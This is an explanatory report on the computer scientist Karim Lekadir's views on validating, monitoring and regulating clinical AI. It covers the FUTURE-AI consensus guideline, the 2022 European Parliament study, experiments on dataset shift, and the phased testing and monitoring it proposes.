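# Karim Lekadir's views on deploying and regulating clinical AI safely

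## Karim Lekadir's work and the record of his views

Karim Lekadir is a computer scientist who directs the Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Lab at the University of Barcelona. He works mainly on software that interprets medical images, including versions for places with few specialists. Since 2021 he has also written about the problem that hospitals use few of the many medical AI tools researchers build. He was the lead author of a 2022 study of healthcare AI for the European Parliament. He also led the group that wrote FUTURE-AI, a guideline of 30 recommended practices for trustworthy healthcare AI, which the medical journal BMJ published in February 2025.

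Lekadir did little of this work alone. He has stated some views in interviews and written others with three colleagues, while FUTURE-AI's 30 practices come from a vote among 117 experts. A sentence in FUTURE-AI may express his own view or only a compromise he accepted so that a large group could agree. The small group and the large one reached different conclusions on at least one point, who should test a medical AI tool.

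### Career

Lekadir is a research professor at ICREA, a Catalan research institution. According to ICREA, he studied mathematics and computer science in France and Germany, took his doctorate at Imperial College London and was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Before joining ICREA, he held a Spanish Ramón y Cajal research fellowship and coordinated two large European projects, one on heart data and one on cancer imaging, according to his biography in European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist*. He has since led or co-led work in 18 EU-funded projects.

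His interest in poorly served regions has a family background. His mother, a Berber from Algeria, told him about young women who died in pregnancy or childbirth in mountain areas without doctors. In *The mathematician who uses AI to save mothers and babies in Africa*, Sáez (2026) suggests that these stories helped steer him towards medicine. A European Research Council grant now funds his work on medical imaging in rural Africa, including an AI-assisted ultrasound project in Kenya. In 2024 he was general chair of MICCAI, the main scientific conference on medical image computing, and brought it to Marrakesh for its first meeting in Africa.

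He also co-founded Fedder AI, a company that works on distributed AI, so he writes about testing and regulation as someone who builds these tools and would have to follow the rules himself. That gives him first-hand knowledge of what developers skip, and an interest in rules that a university lab or a small company can afford.

### The record from 2021 to 2026

The first document, *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues, 2021), covers only medical imaging. It turns six principles into a 55-point checklist for people who design, test, use or regulate imaging AI. Its 16 authors, five of them from Lekadir's lab, drew on five European imaging projects, including the cancer project he coordinated. They cited a survey from Australia and New Zealand in which most radiologists expected AI to improve their field, but over 80% of respondents had not used it in daily work. They also complained that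 developers rarely provide a way to monitor imaging AI once it is in use. A later guideline has the same name, so "the 2021 imaging guideline" is a safer label for this paper.

Two items from February 2022 bring the reader closer to Lekadir himself. In an interview of 9 February, the European Science-Media Hub's *Prof. Karim Lekadir* (2022), he answered in his own words. Asked about the risks of medical AI, he named five:

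- errors that harm patients
- bias against some groups of patients
- confusion over who answers for a mistake
- cyberattacks and breaches of privacy
- clinicians and patients who do not trust the tool, even a good one

Lekadir thought software that outlines organs and lesions on a scan had already proved useful and saved clinicians time, but that tools for diagnosis or treatment still needed work to show they were clinically safe.

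Two days later he presented the Parliament study, then still unfinished, at an online workshop of STOA, the Parliament's panel on science and technology. Antunes and Delgado Callico (2022) summarised the event in *Ethical issues in the Covid-19 pandemic*, paraphrasing his remarks. (They date it to 12 February, a Saturday, but the European Parliament's (2022) event page and the interview both give 11 February.) By their account, he said that validation should run in parallel with development and that clinicians should stay at the centre of decisions, with AI in support. He also listed seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Five of them match principles in the 2021 imaging guideline, and the other two are accuracy and durability. The list omitted the guideline's principle of universality, which holds that a tool should work beyond the place where its developers built it.

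*Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, the Parliament study, appeared in June 2022. It reviews the literature, without a systematic search, and sets out seven risks and seven policy options. Lekadir wrote it with his lab colleague Catherine Gallin, Anna Tselioudis Garmendia of Imperial College London, and Gianluca Quaglio, the Parliament official who also administered the study. A disclaimer makes the four authors solely responsible for the content, so the study can't be taken as the Parliament's position.

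In one passage, the four authors compare checklists that developers can use to assess their own tools. They describe ALTAI, a checklist from an expert group set up by the European Commission, as too general for medicine, and find an Australian team's medical checklist short on detail. They then present FUTURE-AI as the guideline that fills the gap, and reprint sample questions from its version of 27 February 2022. Lekadir was leading the development of that guideline, and both he and Gallin had signed the 2021 version. They credit it to "a network of EC-funded research projects" and international experts, and Lekadir's part in it appears only in the citation. The recommendation may well be sound, but it adds no independent support for the guideline, because Lekadir and his co-authors are recommending his own project.

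The BMJ then published *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) on 5 February 2025. The paper names 49 authors, who write on behalf of the whole consortium. In March, Lekadir spoke to clinicians on the subject at the European Society of Cardiology's Cardiovascular Round Table in Guermantes, France. *Patient participation at the 2nd European Society of Cardiology CRT*, an account of the meeting, puts the audience at about 80 people, including patient advocates and staff of drug and technology companies. In April, the podcast AI-ready Healthcare released *Karim Lekadir* (2025), a 43-minute interview on health equity. ICREA also lists invited talks at the Mobile World Congress, on a code of practice for healthcare AI, and at the European Congress of Radiology, on staff shortages in poorer countries.

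The latest item is Sáez's profile of 30 November 2026 in the Catalan newspaper Ara. It quotes Lekadir directly, but the English edition is labelled "unverified translation", so its exact wording is weak evidence of what he said. He talks about purpose and about designing projects with the people who will use them, but does not discuss EU law. His own spoken remarks on accountability date from February 2022, two and a half years before the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, came into force.

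### How the experts wrote FUTURE-AI

The consortium used a modified Delphi process. Delphi organisers send draft statements to a panel of experts, collect votes and comments, and revise the statements, repeating this until the panel largely agrees. Lekadir and colleagues describe eight rounds over 24 months in the BMJ paper.

In the first round, six groups of three experts, all from the five European imaging projects, each drafted practices for one principle. After removing overlaps, they had 55 preliminary recommendations. The 2021 imaging guideline also has 55 checklist points and comes from the same five projects, so it is very probably the published result of this round.

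For the second round, the organisers expanded the consortium to 72 people, including ethicists, lawyers, social scientists and industry staff. They found candidates through the literature, their own networks and online searches, looking especially for expertise and regions the consortium lacked. The 72 members rated every recommendation on a five-point scale from "absolutely essential" to "not important at all". The organisers kept those with more than 90% agreement for further discussion, merged some and discarded those that drew strong criticism, mostly ones that prescribed a specific method. This left 22 recommendations and 16 points of contention.

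In the third round the panel argued over those points, including whether clinical evaluation should take place at many centres or at the site that will use the tool. The final guideline asks for both. The panel also widened the scope from imaging to all of healthcare, because it thought most of the recommendations applied there too, and the list grew to 30. The fourth round dealt with wording and with how strongly to recommend each practice, separately for research prototypes and for tools meant for patients. Lekadir and the paper's last author, Martijn Starmans, then drafted the manuscript, and the experts commented on it.

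The sixth round added 44 new participants, including patient advocates, regulatory experts and more people from Africa, Latin America and Asia. When they failed to agree on a practice, it was usually because they had misread it or found it unclear. The experts settled the remaining issues in four online meetings in June 2023. They dropped a recommendation that third parties carry out clinical evaluations because they thought it impractical at scale, especially where resources are short. A year earlier, in the 2022 Parliament study, Lekadir and colleagues had listed evaluation by independent third parties among their best practices. The two texts do not show whether Lekadir changed his mind or the consortium outvoted him.

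By the final vote, the consortium had 117 members from 50 countries: the 72, some of the 44, and several others. Every practice passed with less than 5% disagreement. If all 117 voted, at most five people opposed any one practice. Most of the dispute was about whether a practice should be "recommended" or "highly recommended".

An earlier preprint, *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), gives the same figures for experts, countries, practices and disagreement. It describes the same process as seven rounds and a separate final vote, which the BMJ version counts as eight rounds. In one substantive change, the BMJ version adds that perfect fairness might be impossible in practice, and that developers should aim for performance that is at least highly similar across groups.

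The initials of the six principles spell the guideline's name:

- Fairness: a tool should perform equally well, or nearly so, for all groups of patients.
- Universality: it should work for new patients, new users and, where relevant, new hospitals.
- Traceability: developers should document the tool and provide for monitoring it throughout its life.
- Usability: the people it is meant for should be able to reach a clinical goal with it, efficiently and safely.
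- Robustness: it should stay accurate when the input data vary, in ways that developers expected or did not.
- Explainability: it should give clinically meaningful information about the logic behind its output.

The second-round panel asked for a seventh group of "general" practices, which covers matters such as privacy, regulation, and patient and clinician involvement.

### What the consensus is evidence of

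The vote shows that a large and varied group of experts, once recruited, could agree on these 30 practices. Their agreement has some value because a practice that made no sense to a regulator or could not work in a poor country had several chances to fail, and the third-party rule did fail.

The near-unanimity is less impressive than it looks, though, because a Delphi process is designed to produce agreement. Organisers rewrite or remove whatever people object to. Here they removed the most specific items early, and people agree more easily that developers should "evaluate potential biases" than on a particular test and pass mark. The voters had also joined a project to write such a guideline, and many had spent two years on its text. People who thought the whole approach mistaken had little reason to join. The six principles received even less scrutiny than the practices, because they were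 in place before the 72 experts joined, and the experts were surveyed only on whether the principles were adequate.

The Delphi process was never meant to test whether the practices improve care, and none of the eight rounds measured what happens to patients. To find out, researchers would have to compare missed diagnoses, complications or deaths between tools whose developers followed the practices and tools whose developers did not. Lekadir and colleagues acknowledge in the BMJ paper that some recommendations still lack a clear standard for carrying them out, which would make such a comparison hard to run.

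### Validation, dataset shift and monitoring

Lekadir's argument about why tools fail depends on four technical terms. Suppose a team trains a model to find tumours on mammograms from one hospital in Barcelona.

Internal validation means testing a model on data similar to its training data, often from the same hospital. For example, a team might set aside a fifth of its mammograms before training and then check how many tumours the model finds in them.

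External validation means testing the model on separate data, ideally from other hospitals, machines and populations. Here the team might send the model to a hospital in Poland that uses another manufacturer's scanner. Papers use "external" differently, so it helps to check what each one means. FUTURE-AI's examples of external data include a newly collected dataset from the same site, which is a much easier test.

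Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If the Barcelona hospital begins to screen younger women, whose breasts tend to be denser, the model will be given images unlike most of those in its training data. In the 2022 Parliament study, Lekadir and his co-authors list dataset shift among the main causes of AI errors, along with noisy inputs and unexpected changes in the clinical setting.

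Post-deployment monitoring means checking a tool's inputs, outputs and performance while it is in clinical use. For example, a hospital could compare the model's readings with biopsy results and later diagnoses every six months, and investigate if the share of missed tumours had risen. Validation before launch cannot replace this, because the hospital's scanner or patient population may change the following year.

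## Why accurate medical AI fails in clinics

Lekadir gives his fullest explanation of these failures in the 2022 Parliament study. He and his colleagues argue that even a tool trained on plenty of good data can go wrong in a clinic because of noisy inputs, dataset shift or unexpected situations. They also blame problems outside the software, such as untrained users and hospital records that the tool can't read.

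### Noisy inputs and unexpected situations

Their example of noise is ultrasound, where the quality of a scan depends on the operator's experience, the patient's cooperation and whether it is done in an emergency. A model that did well on clean images may give poor answers when the image is poor. The authors expect some bad scans even in rich countries with well-trained staff. Bad scans are presumably more common where operators have had little training, which would matter for projects like Lekadir's in Kenya.

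Lekadir and his co-authors illustrate the problem of unexpected situations with a thought experiment from Yu and Kohane, two researchers at Harvard Medical School. Suppose a model has learned to treat dense round spots on a chest X-ray as signs of lung disease. If a technician forgets to remove the adhesive connectors of a heart monitor, or the patient rests a hand with a wedding ring on the chest, the model reports a lesion. A radiologist would probably recognise the ring at once. Lekadir and his co-authors give no recorded case of such an error.

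### Three experiments on dataset shift

The evidence for dataset shift is much better. The Parliament study relies on three experiments from 2018 to 2020, but their models are now old, and the original papers are less negative than the study's summary.

*Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation* (Campello, Gkontra and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Lekadir's own group with him as last author, describes a 2020 competition called the M&Ms challenge. Competitors had to write software that outlines the heart's two lower chambers, and the muscle around the left one, on MRI scans. The organisers collected 375 scans from six hospitals in Spain, Germany and Canada, which used machines from four manufacturers. For training, each team got 150 scans from Siemens and Philips machines with expert outlines, 25 from General Electric machines without outlines, and none from Canon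 machines. The organisers then ran the models of 14 teams on 160 new scans, 40 from each manufacturer.

One of their scores was the Dice coefficient, which measures how far the region marked by the model, $P$, overlaps with the region marked by the expert, $G$:

$$\text{Dice}(P,G) = \frac{2|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

A score of 1 means that the two regions match exactly, and 0 that they don't overlap at all.

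The organisers also ran two standard models for comparison. One scored 6% lower on General Electric scans and 1.3% lower on Canon scans than on Siemens and Philips scans. The other scored 2.7% and 1.3% lower. The best team lost less than 2% on either, while one team lost 51% on Canon scans. Accuracy on familiar machines was a poor predictor of these losses. Two teams averaged about 0.83 and 0.84 on Siemens and Philips scans, but on Canon scans the first did 1% better and the second almost 10% worse.

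The three best teams trained their models on altered copies of the scans, for example with added noise or changed contrast, to cover a wider range of images. They used no special method for adapting to a new scanner. The Parliament study cites the challenge as evidence that models trained on scans from two manufacturers' machines lose accuracy on scans from other manufacturers' machines. Most of the models did lose accuracy, but good training removed much of the loss, and a cardiologist can see a bad outline and redraw it.

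In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, then tested it on new X-rays from both and on X-rays from Indiana University's network. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.931 on the new X-rays from the two training hospitals, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

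Zech and colleagues traced much of this gap to models identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH, so a model could score well by recognising Mount Sinai's X-rays and rating them all as more likely to show pneumonia. A network could tell which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. To test the explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was roughly ten times as common at one as at the other, the model did better on X-rays from those two hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

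The pooled score of 0.931 therefore overstated the model's ability. The same model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its performance at either hospital it had trained on. Models trained at just one of the two hospitals give cleaner evidence of dataset shift. The NIH model's score fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model's fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH. Neither score fell significantly in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a moderate drop.

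The most dramatic figure in the Parliament study comes from a retinal model made by DeepMind, Google's AI company, with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the model, which has two stages. The first network turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map of tissue types. The second uses the map to recommend how urgently a specialist should see the patient. On 997 patients, the model gave the wrong recommendation 5.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists working from the same scans.

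The team then tried it on scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's machine. Lekadir and colleagues write that the error rate rose to "a staggering 46%". They call this diagnostic error, although the 5.5% counts wrong referrals, and they don't mention that De Fauw and colleagues then retrained the first network to recognise tissues in the new machine's scans. The team left the second network, trained to identify disease on nearly 15,000 scans, unchanged. Referral accuracy on the new machine then matched the original level. The failure was serious, but the developers could fix it without collecting thousands of new diagnoses. A hospital that bought a new scanner and didn't check the model's results would not have known that the model needed fixing.

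More recent but less exact evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Artificial Intelligence in Liver Transplantation*, a review, reports that models often rank patients less well in new settings, and that their predicted risks match actual outcomes less closely. Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) reports that models that score 84 to 90% on tests of medical knowledge score 45 to 69% on clinical decisions and 40 to 50% on patient safety. Those figures come from other publications and compare different kinds of question, so they don't show how much accuracy a current tool loses when it moves to another hospital. Not every model does badly on unfamiliar data, however. *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection* reports 93% accuracy on a separate set of chest X-rays.

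### Misuse, bias and poor fit

An accurate tool can also fail because people misuse it. Lekadir and his co-authors first blame design, because computer scientists often build medical tools with little help from clinicians, who then have to adapt to software that doesn't suit their work. They also blame inadequate training, citing a survey of 484 students from 19 British medical schools in which none had received any compulsory teaching on AI.

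As an example of misuse by patients, the authors give phone apps that check photographs of skin for signs of cancer. They cite a 2020 evaluation of six such apps by Freeman and colleagues, who concluded that people can't rely on them to find every melanoma. This is an odd example of misuse, because the apps were inaccurate and would have given careful users wrong answers too. Across the section, the authors give good reasons to expect misuse but don't measure how often it harms anyone.

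Good average performance can conceal the effects of biased data. The study's best-known example is an American algorithm that helped decide which patients should get extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

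Some bias arises because training data include too few patients from certain groups. A large American lung-screening trial, whose scans developers might use for training, enrolled about 53,000 smokers, of whom only 4% were Black. The diagnoses themselves can also be biased. A Danish study of about 7 million people found that doctors diagnosed women later than men for the vast majority of diseases. A model trained on such records may learn to miss early disease in women. A test on the same records would count those misses as correct, and so would a test at another hospital where doctors also diagnosed women late. External validation can therefore detect the scanner problem in the retinal model but miss this bias.

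Finally, Lekadir and colleagues describe obstacles that remain even when a tool is safe, fair and well tested. Hospitals keep records in different formats, and much of their content is unstructured, so staff would have to clean and relabel it at considerable cost. The tool may not connect to the hospital's other software. It may also require staff to change how they work, or doctors to explain a computer's prediction of dementia to a patient who feels well. Lekadir's team had therefore recognised organisational barriers by 2022, which matters for judging the rival explanations below.

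### The claim about trust

In interviews, Lekadir puts more weight on trust. Before a radiology congress in July 2022, he told Nicholls, in *Building trustworthy AI systems for cancer imaging*, that developers had concentrated on accuracy and robustness, "but that is not enough". He said a tool might work well for white patients but less well for Black patients, and that users sometimes resist complex models whose decisions they can't understand. He also called it a crucial mistake that developers had involved clinicians so little. In February he had told the European Science-Media Hub that people might reject even a good tool because they did not understand it. He suggested educating clinicians and the public more, and involving both throughout development.

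Lekadir's point that accuracy alone doesn't get a tool used is easy to accept. He also implies that people will use a tool if its developers consult them during development and make it fair and understandable, but he offers no evidence for this prediction in either interview.

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (Goisauf, 2025), which Lekadir co-wrote with ten others, reports on a two-day workshop of 14 academic experts in Berlin. The group concluded that people put more trust in other people and institutions than in tools. A patient who trusts her doctor's judgement of a model's output may care little about how the model explains it. Doctors don't necessarily need explanations in daily use either, though these help when a doctor disagrees with the model. The paper also cites criticism of the "deficit model", the idea that members of the public distrust a technology because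 they don't understand it. Lekadir's 2022 call for education relied partly on that idea.

The workshop took place in May 2022, between the two interviews, so the paper's 2025 date isn't evidence that he later changed his mind. The workshop included no observation of clinicians choosing whether to use a tool. The paper calls for studies of whether following the rules makes clinicians and patients trust AI more.

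### Rival explanations

Perry, Hammond and colleagues (2026), in *Missing infrastructure for real-world predictive AI impact*, argue that the main barrier for tools that predict a person's risk of disease is now organisational. They cite an estimate of nearly 250,000 papers on new prediction models between 1950 and 2024. According to THIS Institute, a research centre at Cambridge, general practices never use most such tools.

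Perry and colleagues explain that a university team wins a grant and publishes a model, and then the money runs out. For the tool to guide care, an organisation has to become its legal manufacturer, run a quality system and monitor its safety for as long as anyone uses it. Few universities or hospitals want that job, partly because of the liability. The University of Cambridge took it on in 2020 for CanRisk, a cancer-risk tool that has since supported over 3 million assessments. The University of Birmingham did the same in 2025 for PsyMetRiC, which predicts heart and metabolic disease in young people with severe mental illness.

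This fits academic labs like Lekadir's well, but the Parliament study largely leaves it out, assigning tasks to "AI manufacturers" without addressing whether a university's tool will have one. Two successes are weak evidence, though, and some of the authors work at the two universities concerned. CanRisk also had two decades of research behind it. Poor science is another problem, and finding a manufacturer would not solve it. *From bedside to bench* notes that reviewers judged almost 90% of prognostic models for COVID-19 to be at high risk of bias.

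British evidence supports the broader point that hospitals aren't ready for AI. *A system-level analysis of challenges and strategies for scaling artificial intelligence*, a qualitative study of the NHS AI Lab, found that many health-service providers lack the expertise to assess and buy AI. The King's Fund's *Infrastructure for innovation* describes staff who like the idea of AI but work with crashing computers and unstable internet connections, which more trust in AI would do little to fix.

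In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, the American cardiologist Eric Topol says that many finished commercial products go unused, which the lack of a manufacturer can't explain. He counts 44 randomised trials of AI for colonoscopy, which together show that doctors find more precancerous polyps with it, yet it has not become standard practice. He blames a lack of coordination and problems with payment. Meanwhile, doctors have adopted language models, though he finds very little evidence that these improve patients' health. He cites a March 2026 survey of 1,700 doctors by the American Medical Association, in which 72% used generative AI for at least one purpose.

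His picture of neglected imaging tools seems to clash with Angus, Khera and colleagues, in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, a 2025 report from a summit held by the medical journal JAMA. They say that 90% of US health systems have adopted some type of AI in imaging. Both can be right, because a system with one tool in one department counts as an adopter, even if most of its patients never benefit. The available figures measure quite different things, and all of them reach these reports from other surveys or papers:

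| What the figure counts | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US health systems with some AI in medical imaging | 90% | Angus and colleagues |
| Surveyed doctors using generative AI for any purpose | 72% | Topol |
| Surveyed doctors using it in direct patient care | 35% | Topol |
| Clinical AI pilots that don't reach sustained use | about 60% | Digital Medicine Society |
| Clinical departments that move from evaluation to routine use | 15–25% | Digital Medicine Society |

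Angus and colleagues think the main barrier for tools other than those used in imaging or built into patient records is probably that hospitals doubt they will get enough value. Buyers pay for training, maintenance and monitoring as well as the licence, and insurers rarely cover the cost. They add that clinicians' and patients' lack of trust may further dampen enthusiasm. The Digital Medicine Society gives lack of trust a larger role, calling it a consistent barrier, especially when clinicians find outputs hard to interpret or check.

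The spread of language models is hard to reconcile with Lekadir's claim. If doctors waited for the qualities he lists, they should have been slow to use these models, which are opaque and trained on data few doctors could describe. Doctors may trust chatbots because they are used to them, in which case trust matters but has little to do with fairness or documentation. Or convenience may matter more than trust, since a doctor can open a chatbot on her phone, while a colonoscopy tool needs a budget and the hospital's approval. The adoption figures don't show which explanation is right, but under either one a developer could do everything Lekadir recommends and still find few users. His claim that accuracy is not enough is better supported, and the colonoscopy trials are evidence for it.

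Language models have done well in tests. Topol describes six experiments, published together in Science, that compared physicians with two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o1, on written cases. Newer models had overtaken both by the time the paper appeared. The results suggested that such models could improve clinical reasoning, and in a simulation of emergency-room decisions o1 did better than two doctors at the initial triage. But a simulation puts no real patient at risk, and it can't show whether a busy doctor would notice a wrong answer or whether a hospital could connect the system to its records. Topol objects that most publications on language models in medicine use case studies, simulations or actors, which he calls "hardly representative of the messy world" of practice. He found a few exceptions, including a single-centre trial in which ophthalmologists using AI reached the right diagnosis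 in 92.2% of cases, compared with 75.4% without it.

Lekadir developed his explanation for earlier tools, mostly software that analyzes images. Both 2022 interviews predate ChatGPT, and neither discusses language models. The 2025 workshop paper comes closest, with a brief remark that its points about trust can also be relevant to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's chatbots. It doesn't cover how doctors should judge a chatbot's answers or why so many already use one.

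## Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

In response to these failures, Lekadir proposes testing tools in stages, each closer to real practice, and continuing to check them once clinicians use them. The 2022 Parliament study and FUTURE-AI both recommend this, but neither says much about the cost.

### Four phases of testing

The most concrete plan appears in the Parliament study, where Lekadir and colleagues credit it to Larson and colleagues at Stanford. Larson's group proposed it in 2021 for AI that interprets diagnostic images. The invented mammogram model from Barcelona can show how it works.

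In the first phase, feasibility, the developers test the model in the laboratory under ideal conditions, usually on one small dataset, and compare it with existing software or expert radiologists. It doesn't yet have to cope with poor images, and the team may publish the results even though the model isn't ready for patients. If the model finds far fewer tumours than existing software, the team has little reason to continue.

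In the capability phase, developers imitate clinical conditions in the laboratory. They might blur some mammograms, simulate another manufacturer's scanner, and watch what radiologists do when the model is wrong. If the model gives confident readings of unusable images, the developers revise it.

The effectiveness phase tests the model in real clinics, mainly to confirm that it performs as well there as it did in the laboratory. It might miss more tumours at one hospital, for example, because technicians there position patients differently. The developers would then work with the hospital on the problem, update the model and retest it, first in the laboratory and then in the clinic.

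Durability, the last phase, continues as long as clinicians use the model. The manufacturer includes ways to detect and report errors, and collects users' comments. If errors accumulate, the manufacturer improves the model, perhaps with more training data, and repeats the laboratory tests before clinicians use the new version.

A model must succeed in each phase before it enters the next. This saves money, because a model that does badly in the laboratory will almost certainly do badly in a clinic. However, Lekadir and his co-authors don't set pass marks, so someone still has to decide how many tumours a model can miss and still pass.

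The name "effectiveness" also overstates what the third phase measures. In medicine the word usually means that patients do better, but here it mainly means that accuracy holds up. Lekadir and his co-authors warn that even an accurate, fair and easy-to-use tool may not benefit patients, and they want developers to measure health outcomes and costs as well. A rival scheme from IBM researchers, which they also describe, is modelled on drug testing and has a much better test for tools that influence treatment. Its third phase is a randomised trial of whether the AI changes patients' outcomes and whether doctors trust it too much.

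### External validation

Internal validation tends to overstate performance because the same machines produced the test and training images, the same doctors labelled them, and the patients come from the same area. A model can exploit any of these similarities, as the pneumonia model did when it learned to recognise hospitals. Lekadir and his co-authors add that the problem affects even careful developers.

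Lekadir and his co-authors cite a 2019 review by Kim and colleagues of more than 500 papers on radiology AI, which found that only 6% of the algorithms had been externally validated. Because the review covered research papers from before the pandemic, the figure is weak evidence about the products hospitals buy today.

Even with outside data, models can be compared fairly only if hospitals define the disease in the same way. Larson and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 severity on chest scans. Some radiologists recorded only whether the disease was present, others used four or six categories, and others added up scores for parts of the lung, to a maximum of 24, 25 or 35. Models trained on different scales can't be compared directly. The Parliament study suggests that medical societies should set the definitions, so that developers don't each choose their own.

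It also recommends shared reference datasets, on which developers can test competing models. Examples are the Cancer Imaging Archive, which the US National Cancer Institute set up in 2010, and EuCanImage, a European repository project that Lekadir coordinated. Shared datasets make models easier to compare, but a public dataset can end up in a model's training data, and then it is no longer an external test. FUTURE-AI recommends that developers confirm this hasn't happened.

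### Local clinical validity

A tool can pass an external test and still be a poor choice for a particular hospital. FUTURE-AI therefore recommends gathering evidence of local clinical validity, meaning that the tool performs well with the patients, equipment and workflow of the site that will use it. Lekadir and colleagues suggest testing it on local records, comparing it with local clinicians and checking that it works with the hospital's computer systems. If it does worse than expected, the developers should adjust it and test it again.

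The following example uses invented numbers to show why the patient population matters. A model detects 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who don't (its specificity). A specialist clinic and a screening programme each use it on 1,000 people. The disease affects 20% of the clinic's patients and 2% of the people screened.

| | Specialist clinic | Screening programme |
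|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 69% | 16% |

In general, if $p$ is the share of people with the disease, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both places, so an external test that reported only those two figures would show no difference. But staff in the screening programme would have to follow up more than five false alarms for every real case. They might still want the model, since a person who tests negative has only about a 0.2% chance of having the disease. They could also set a stricter threshold for alarms, though the model would then miss more cases. A local test would let them make that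 choice before launch.

### Many hospitals or one?

The experts disagreed over multi-centre and local evaluation. There is a good case on each side, though the BMJ paper doesn't set out their arguments.

The main advantage of a multi-centre study is its size. A local test of 1,000 people in the screening programme above would include only 20 with the disease. If the model detected 18 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%. The same test would measure the false alarm rate to within about two percentage points. So a small hospital can find out for itself whether a tool will produce more false alarms than its staff can handle, but it needs larger studies to know how often the tool misses disease.

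A tool's average performance across ten hospitals can hide its failure at one of them. A study done elsewhere also cannot show whether the tool will connect to a particular hospital's records or slow down its clinic.

The consortium asks for both external and local evaluation, which seems right because each can reveal faults the other might miss. The guideline "highly recommends" evaluation on external data or at several sites even for research prototypes, but it gives local evaluation that rating only for tools meant for patients. Tools designed for a single centre don't need clinical studies elsewhere.

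In *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiology, Kemper, Erenstein and colleagues (2024) take a similar view. They would consider a tool for wide use only after an open assessment of its value, including how local patients, scanning protocols and care affect its performance. They rate the evidence for this as moderate. Their agreement is not fully independent, because one of them, Martijn Starmans, is also the last author of FUTURE-AI.

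### Who should do the testing

In the Parliament study, Lekadir and his three co-authors want specialised third parties, such as clinical research organisations or institutes that maintain reference datasets, to carry out external validation. They call this "an important proposal" for certification. The FUTURE-AI experts rejected a similar rule for clinical evaluations as impractical.

There is a strong case for independent testing, because a developer that tests its own tool can choose the dataset, the measure of success and the threshold for alarms, and has money or a reputation at stake. But a clinical evaluation needs patients, staff and months of work, and few organisations may be able to do one. If a poor country required an independent evaluation of every tool, its clinics might wait years for software that could help them now. The consortium's paper gives no figures on cost or capacity,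 so it is hard to judge how impractical the rule would have been. Many of the experts, including Lekadir, also build such tools and would have had to pay for outside testing or find someone else to pay for it.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the Parliament study mainly discusses validation on separate data, while the consortium rejected third-party evaluation in clinics. An independent body could hold a secret set of scans and run many models on it at modest cost. Lekadir's group helped do something similar for heart scans in the M&Ms challenge. Independent testing on hidden data, followed by local trials run by hospitals, would preserve much of what the Parliament study recommended. FUTURE-AI permits this arrangement but doesn't require it.

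### Monitoring after deployment

If the Barcelona model passes its tests and the hospital starts using it, FUTURE-AI recommends several kinds of monitoring, which work at different speeds.

Automatic checks find problems fastest. Software can reject a mammogram with missing data, the wrong format or poor image quality before the model processes it, and can flag implausible results afterwards. These checks don't require the correct diagnosis, so they could reveal a change of scanner on the first day.

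The model should also report a reliable estimate of its uncertainty. Uncertainty estimates are calibrated if they match what happens. For example, of the mammograms to which the model gives an 80% chance of cancer, about 80% should turn out to show cancer. Radiologists can then spend more time on doubtful cases. The estimates may stop being calibrated when the hospital's patients change, so staff have to recheck them.

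Logs record who used the tool, what data it received, what it predicted and what the clinician decided. If radiologists went from overruling the model in one case out of ten to almost never overruling it, the log would show the change, but someone would still have to find out whether the model had improved or the radiologists had stopped checking it.

Periodic audits retest the model on new local data to check for lower accuracy, new biases and changes in how clinicians use it. The guideline gives yearly or twice-yearly audits as examples, while the Parliament study gives monthly or quarterly ones. For mammograms, even monthly audits would tend to detect a rise in false alarms well before a rise in missed tumours, because a suspicious reading usually leads to more tests within weeks, while a tumour the model missed may not come to light for a year or more.

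If an audit finds a problem, the developers should update the model and evaluate it again, as far as device law allows. The hospital should also name the people responsible for risk management, audits, maintenance and supervision. An internal team or an outside company could do the audits, but Lekadir and his co-authors acknowledge that they haven't settled who should.

Of FUTURE-AI's 30 practices, 13 are "highly recommended" for tools meant for patients but only "recommended" for research prototypes:

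| Group | Practices with the higher rating only for deployable tools |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Evaluate bias and correct it where needed |
| Universality | Show local clinical validity |
| Traceability | Manage risks; check inputs and outputs; audit and update; log use; assign governance roles |
| Usability | Provide human oversight; train users; test users' experience; test clinical benefit and safety |
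| General | Comply with regulations; address ethical issues specific to the application |

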